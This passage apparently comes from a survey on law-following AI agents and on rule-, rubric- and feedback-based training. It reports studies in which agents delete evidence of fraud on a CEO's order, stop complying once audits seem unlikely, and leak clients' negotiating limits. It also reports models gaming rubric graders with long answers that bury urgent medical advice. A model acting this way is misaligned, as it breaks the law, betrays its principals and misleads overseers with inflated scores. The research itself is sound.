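An employer can also order an agent to do something seriously criminal. *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) simulates this with an agent that monitors staff messages at a financial firm. An employee finds evidence of fraud, confronts the chief executive and then sends a message saying he is bleeding in the basement. The chief executive tells the agent to delete the employee's messages. Sixteen models each faced this scenario ten times and deleted evidence in 105 of the 160 runs. Twelve models did so in at least half their runs. The other four, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2, never did, and GPT-5.2 tried to get help every time. The prompt told the agent to obey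 the chief executive and protect profits, so this is an extreme test and doesn't estimate ordinary behaviour.

None of these studies included the newest models, whose rates may be quite different. But the variation between models suggests that general training doesn't reliably make an agent keep the rules. Some of the failures would have been easy to prevent with a program that checks an investment limit or a supplier's certificate before the agent acts. Such a program runs the check even when a message is urgent. Many of the other violations, such as describing a risk too mildly, are much harder to define in a formal rule.

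### Law-following AI and its critics

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) give the fullest defence of putting law first. They argue that AI agents should serve their users or employers loyally but refuse to break the law for them, at least where the stakes are high. They worry most about government, because a human official might refuse an unlawful order, and replacing officials with obedient AI "henchmen" would remove that protection.

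Like Kolt and colleagues, they prefer law to values that a company chooses, because law has more public legitimacy. In 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943, and critics accused the company of building its employees' politics into the product.

The argument from legitimacy supports the overriding premise but not the other four. O'Keefe and colleagues expect agents to read laws in their original wording rather than as code, and they don't claim that following the law is enough for good behaviour.

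Human professionals already rank their duties in a similar way. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, assumes they must obey the law whatever their clients instruct. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) concludes that developers should train agents to be loyal to the person they act for, except where an action would violate the law. This loyalty also limits what the agent's supplier can do. A shopping assistant that hides a cheaper product because its supplier favours certain sellers isn't working entirely for the shopper.

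Current agents often fail at duties to the client too, so a developer who puts law above loyalty still has to make the agent loyal. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested whether 17 open-weight models negotiating for a simulated client stayed loyal, kept her secrets and acted within their authority. The models revealed the client's limit, such as the most she would pay, in 2 to 80 percent of negotiations. In a test with a simple scripted agent, one sentence revealing the limit eliminated everything the client stood to gain.

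A specialist usually works for one client, and a law against hiding income can cost her money even if it is good for everyone else. An AI that follows her preferences might therefore break it. A reader of O'Keefe's earlier essay *Law-Following AI 1* argued that an AI that follows human preferences will obey any law that is obviously a good idea in all circumstances, which would make the proposal unnecessary. That might be true if the AI followed everyone's considered preferences rather than one client's.

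A harder objection is that some laws are unjust. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the law sometimes compels people to do things they think immoral. They say that law-following agents should probably not obey every law in every case, partly because legal systems need some disobedience to develop. People who break an unjust law in protest can force courts and legislatures to reconsider it.

AI agents probably should not copy protesters who break laws they consider unjust. A protester usually acts openly and risks punishment, and other people can decide whether to join her. An AI that prepares tax returns might omit a tax it classified as unjust from a million returns at once, and its clients would face the penalties. Refusing to take part in an injustice is much safer than secretly breaking the law, and the law often allows refusal. But refusal isn't always enough, because in some emergencies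 doing nothing also causes harm.

Perfect obedience could also concentrate power. If every agent followed the latest court ruling, one judge could change the behaviour of all of them in a day. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that randomly chosen panels of judges should hear disputes about the law governing these agents. Where the law is unclear, an agent might predict how a court would rule, but it shouldn't consider the chance of bribing the judge or hiding evidence.

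An agent's reason for obeying also matters. *Superintelligence and Law* distinguishes obeying to avoid sanctions from obeying because the law imposes a duty, and argues that sanctions will fail when nobody can detect the breach. The models that stopped complying once they knew the fine was small and an audit unlikely behaved as if avoiding sanctions were their only reason to obey. The paper leaves open whether developers can train agents to have a real sense of duty, and points out that agents may learn to game any test for it.

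A strict check on each output doesn't depend on the agent's motives, but it needs a way to handle mistaken rules. A tax-filing system can refuse to file a return that breaks a rule and refer the client's objection to an accountant, who can correct the specification if the client is right. A driving system has no time to consult anyone, so its developers have to decide in advance which emergencies justify breaking a rule.

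## How much human feedback remains once the rules are written

An accountant who corrects a tax specification after a client objects is giving feedback, but not the kind used in RLHF. Even if rules alone are not enough, the two weaker claims may hold. One is that rules set minimum requirements and human preferences are used to choose among answers that meet them. The other is that rules written by people replace human comparisons in training. Both leave people a lot of work, mostly on tasks other than rating answers.

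### Six decisions that people still make

| Decision | Example | Who needs to make it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the rules | Whether a tax system follows IRS regulations as well as the statute | A lawyer who knows which rules bind, and someone accountable for the system |
| Translating them | Which income figure the deduction cap uses | An expert in the field working with a programmer |
| Setting parameters | How hard a car can be relied on to brake | Engineers for the data, and a regulator for the acceptable risk |
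| Supplying test cases | Finished tax returns with known answers | Practitioners who did not write the code |
| Making the residual choice | A refund now or a credit towards later tax | The client, or whoever bears the result |
| Revising the rules | An exception for a case nobody foresaw | An expert who sees the failures, and someone with authority to approve the change |

Translating the rules and writing test cases require only expertise. Choosing rules and setting parameters also require authority, because these decisions settle whose interests count. Different people should translate the rules and write the test cases, since someone who misread a rule will probably misread it again when working out the expected answer.

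Only choosing among the options the rules leave open resembles what raters do in RLHF, and the best judge of that choice is often a client with no training.

Revision of the rules never really ends, but it can happen at set times. In *APTER* (2026), a training method built on expert criteria, experts merge redundant criteria and clarify vague ones. The developers adopt approved changes only between training runs, so scores within a run stay comparable.

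When a program can check a rule, people write the rule once and the program applies it to millions of outputs. This saves less human work when applying the rule takes judgement.

### Principles and rubrics that a model applies

Developers can use a language model to apply standards that are too loose for an ordinary program to apply. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) recount in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that Anthropic began by asking raters to judge answers against stated principles such as honesty. In Constitutional AI, which followed in 2022, a model compares the answers itself, using a written list of principles. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that the designers who choose the principles build in some of their own preferences, and that a representative body could choose the principles instead. In 2024, Mu, Helyar and colleagues used a language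 model to grade answers against narrower rules about safety.

Most current designs use rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria, usually written for one question. A language model grader decides which criteria an answer meets. Suppose a rubric for a tax question gives 8 points for the right deduction cap, 3 for explaining how the cap shrinks with income, and −5 for recommending an irrelevant form. An answer that gets the cap right but omits the explanation and recommends the form earns 3 of 11 possible points, a reward of 0.27.

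For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 professionals wrote 19,356 criteria covering 1,100 tasks in law and finance. Independent experts accepted 93.9 percent of the criteria they checked. But when two experts graded the same answers, their agreement was only 0.59 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best of three language models agreed with the experts about as well, at 0.61. The model is therefore a fair substitute for a second expert, but neither is as consistent as a program that checks arithmetic.

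Rubrics also take a lot of expert work to write. HealthBench, a medical benchmark, needed 262 physicians to write its 48,562 criteria, an effort that *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes as impossible to replicate. Language models can write rubrics too, but *Rubricon* (2026), which generates them automatically, still used experts' criteria to test the model it trained.

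### Results in medicine, law and finance

Training on rubrics raises rubric scores. In *ConRub-Med* (2026), it raised a small model's score on the hardest HealthBench questions by 32.7 points, to 39.0. Two experts judged 99.3 percent of the rubric criteria clinically relevant.

Even a good criterion can produce a noisy reward. *RAR^2* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had a grader judge the same answers repeatedly and found that criteria with unstable verdicts made up more than 40 percent of the training signal on HealthBench. Its method collects five verdicts on each answer and drops criteria on which the differences between answers may be mostly noise. If one answer passes a criterion five times and another never does, the criterion is informative, but three passes against two is weak evidence that the answers differ. Compared with ordinary rubric training, the method raised a 30-billion-parameter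 model's score from 69.7 to 74.3 percent on HealthBench and from 38.7 to 41.7 percent on *PRBench*'s hard law and finance questions. Removing the randomness from the grader made its verdicts more stable but reduced its agreement with experts by more than 15 percent.

The evidence from law is stronger in one respect, because it includes tasks with known answers. For *LexReward*, Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026) worked with Chinese legal experts to define good legal answers by their style, content and chain of reasoning. They turned these definitions into rubrics, used the rubric scores to rank pairs of answers, and trained reward models on the pairs. They then tested models on five tasks, including identifying the relevant statute and predicting the length of a prison sentence.

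| Training | Average on the five tasks | Identifying statutes | Financial calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 76.8 | 80.2 |
| Imitating example answers | 60.6 | 75.5 | 81.8 |
| Imitation, then a reward for the right final answer | 60.9 | 80.5 | 75.8 |
| Imitation, then the rubric-based reward model | 66.7 | 78.6 | 89.8 |

Rewarding the right final answer worked best on statutes but made the calculations worse. Cai and colleagues explain that this reward gives full credit to a correct conclusion even when the reasoning is incomplete. However, on a separate test of whole chains of reasoning, imitation had scored 56.0, and the rubric-based reward added only 0.4 points.

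### How models game a rubric

A model can score higher on the kind of rubric used in training while giving worse answers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics. The model's coverage, which is its score on HealthBench's criteria for each question, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0, as scored on a separate set of physicians' criteria not used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

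The paper attributes the problem to adding up points. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria of equal weight, and one of them is to send the patient to hospital. An answer that omits this can still score 0.9 by meeting the other nine, such as advice on rest, fluids and follow-up. The paper proposes grouping related criteria and giving credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. If the referral belongs to a group of three, omitting it lowers the score by 0.3 instead of 0.1.

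Grouping raised appropriateness to 36.8 and coverage to 35.0, but appropriateness was still far below the untrained model's. Shortening answers by 42 percent barely helped. A model trained to imitate the example answers released with the rubric data scored much higher on appropriateness, at 66.3, but did worse on medical exam questions.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separate two causes of gaming. The first is a grader that gives credit an answer doesn't deserve. Among the criteria that a weak grader newly marked as met by a medical model, the share that three stronger models all rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent during training. With a better grader, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes an extreme version, in which graders still give credit after researchers delete the required information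 from the answer.

The second cause is an incomplete rubric. Even after training with the better grader, judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of medical questions, but judges without the rubric preferred the original model's on 78.4 percent. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, 90.2 percent of the weight was for including something, and only 8.6 percent was for being correct or leaving something out. The trained model's answers became more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

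These two explanations are compatible. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* recovered only 38 percent of the lost appropriateness by having the grader give one score for the whole list, with no points to add up. Missing criteria could plausibly account for much of the rest. Language models made the final judgements in both studies, so the exact sizes of the losses are uncertain. But a physician who read a few dozen of the answers produced after training would probably have noticed that they buried the urgent advice.

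### Preferences among the permitted outputs

Rubrics often mix requirements with matters of taste, which lets a model make up for a broken requirement by doing better on taste. Rules can set a minimum standard only if the two are kept separate. In the simplest design, a verifier rejects every output that breaks a rule, and people compare only outputs that pass. Raters would then never choose between a tax return that claims a forbidden deduction and one that doesn't, so their preference for mistakes that please them would do less harm.

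The verifier still has to run while the model trains, because a reward model trained only on permitted returns has not seen forbidden ones and might score one very highly. The *G3PO* method handles this by never ranking a wrong answer above a right one.

Some designs have a floor only in name. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, trained a model at the investment company Vanguard to rewrite search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades, and the researchers turned the explanations into a rubric. Before training, they checked that a language model using the rubric ranked rewrites as the experts did. The reward was

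R = a · (retrieval score) + (1 − a) · (rubric score)

where a sets the balance between the two. Automatic checks, which the paper calls "floors", reduce the retrieval score if a rewrite drops the question's key words or is badly formatted. But a rewrite that fails both checks completely still keeps 20 percent of its retrieval score, and its rubric score is added on top. The checks are therefore soft constraints. That is reasonable for search queries but would not do for tax returns. The method found relevant documents up to 6 percent more often than training on sparser rewards, though on general-knowledge questions, not financial ones.

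### When no verifier covers the work

For some work, people can judge an output but can't write rules for it. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) studied how few expert judgements are needed to train a model for such work. They trained Qwen3-8B to write 1,000-word stories. Claude Opus 4.1, a much stronger model, stood in for the human expert, writing detailed feedback on a story and scoring it out of 100. A proxy, also based on Qwen3-8B, learned to imitate the expert and supplied the reward.

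Training directly on the expert's scores improved the stories by 39 points. The researchers measured each method that needed less expert feedback by how much of that improvement it recovered.

| Proxy | Expert judgements, compared with direct training | Improvement recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Small model with the expert's grading instructions | Used only to decide when to stop | 8% |
| Small model with rubrics based on expert feedback | About 50 times fewer | Up to 35% |
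| Small model fine-tuned on expert feedback, less data | Up to 20 times fewer | About 80% |
| Small model fine-tuned on expert feedback, more data | 3 times fewer | 100% |

The rubric method used about 3,000 judgements, so direct training must have used roughly 150,000. A twentieth of that is still about 7,500 stories, which would take a human expert 1,250 hours at ten minutes each.

The experts can't do all of this work before training starts. A proxy first learns from stories that the untrained model wrote. As training raises the proxy's scores, the model begins to write different stories, and the expert has never judged anything like them. Training also favours whatever the proxy overrates. Ye and Benton give an approximate formula for a small training step:

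change in expert score ≈ η · average of (expert score × proxy advantage)

The proxy advantage is how far the proxy's score for a story is above its average for that prompt, and η is a step size. Suppose the model writes two stories for one prompt, and the expert's scores are also measured from their average. Early on, the expert's scores are +5 and −5 and the proxy's are +4 and −4. The average product of the two scores is +20, so training improves the stories. Later, the proxy gives +2 to an overwrought story and −2 to a plainer one, while the expert gives them −3 and +3. The average product is now −6, so further training makes the stories worse even as the proxy's scores rise. New expert judgements of the latest stories can correct the proxy, but the researchers found it hard to reverse the damage to the writing model.

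Written feedback was more useful than scores. A proxy trained only on the expert's scores began to mislead the model within 200 steps of every update. Proxies trained on written feedback stayed reliable much longer, and in one comparison written feedback alone worked as well as written feedback with scores. This fits Tan and colleagues' objection that a preference alone leaves out the reasons for it.

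In a second task, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for alignment experiments. Fine-tuned proxies recovered the whole improvement with a tenth as many judgements, but rubrics did no better than the basic grading instructions. The study covers only these two tasks, with one or two runs of each method. Human experts would probably be less consistent than a single language model.

### Written principles as voters

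When developers train on several written principles, they also have to combine them. Hollender and Kraiczy treat each principle as a voter. One voter prefers the more helpful of two answers, for example, and another prefers the less toxic. The reward model learns from all their votes, and its scores should respect two axioms from the theory of voting:

- Pareto optimality: if every principle prefers answer A to answer B, A gets the higher reward.
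- Pairwise majority consistency: if the majority's choices between pairs of answers form a consistent ranking, the reward gives the same ranking.

In 2024, Ge and colleagues proved that standard reward-model training can break both axioms, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarises. An answer can get a higher reward than one that is more helpful and less toxic.

Hollender and Kraiczy show how this can happen with a single principle. In their example, two numbers represent each answer, and the principle scores an answer as half the first number plus the second. The reward model is also a weighted sum, but the squares of its weights must add up to one, so giving more weight to one number leaves less for the other.

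| Answer | Its two numbers | Principle's score | Reward after training, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| C | (−0.01, 0.01) | 0.005 | −0.01 |

Two of the three comparisons involve A, which differs from B and C almost entirely in the first number. Training therefore puts nearly all the weight on that number and ranks B and C, which are close, in the wrong order. Real reward models don't usually have this exact limit, but disagreement between principles has a similar effect, because training penalizes large differences in reward whenever some principle favors the lower-scoring option.

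More flexible reward models don't remove the problem. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proves that Pareto optimality can still fail for polynomials of any fixed degree and for simple neural networks with limits on their weights. Pareto optimality can be guaranteed for weighted sums if the training comparisons cover every direction of difference evenly and the differences are all the same size, but real data rarely look like that. Majority consistency can fail even then. The paper also offers a practical algorithm that still breaks both axioms, but less often than standard training does.

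These axioms govern how a reward combines votes and contain no rules about tax, medicine or option prices. If every principle favoured a tax return with a forbidden deduction over one without it, Pareto optimality would require the return with the deduction to get the higher reward.

Majority consistency can even conflict with the claim that rules set a floor. Of the two letters about the deduction for state and local taxes, one is warm and clear but wrong about the cap, and the other is stiff but correct. If the principles are warmth, clarity and accuracy, the wrong letter wins two votes to one, and the axiom requires the reward to rank it first. A developer could give accuracy more votes or check the cap before the vote. Either way, someone has to decide that accuracy matters more than warmth, because that priority can't be derived from the voting axioms.
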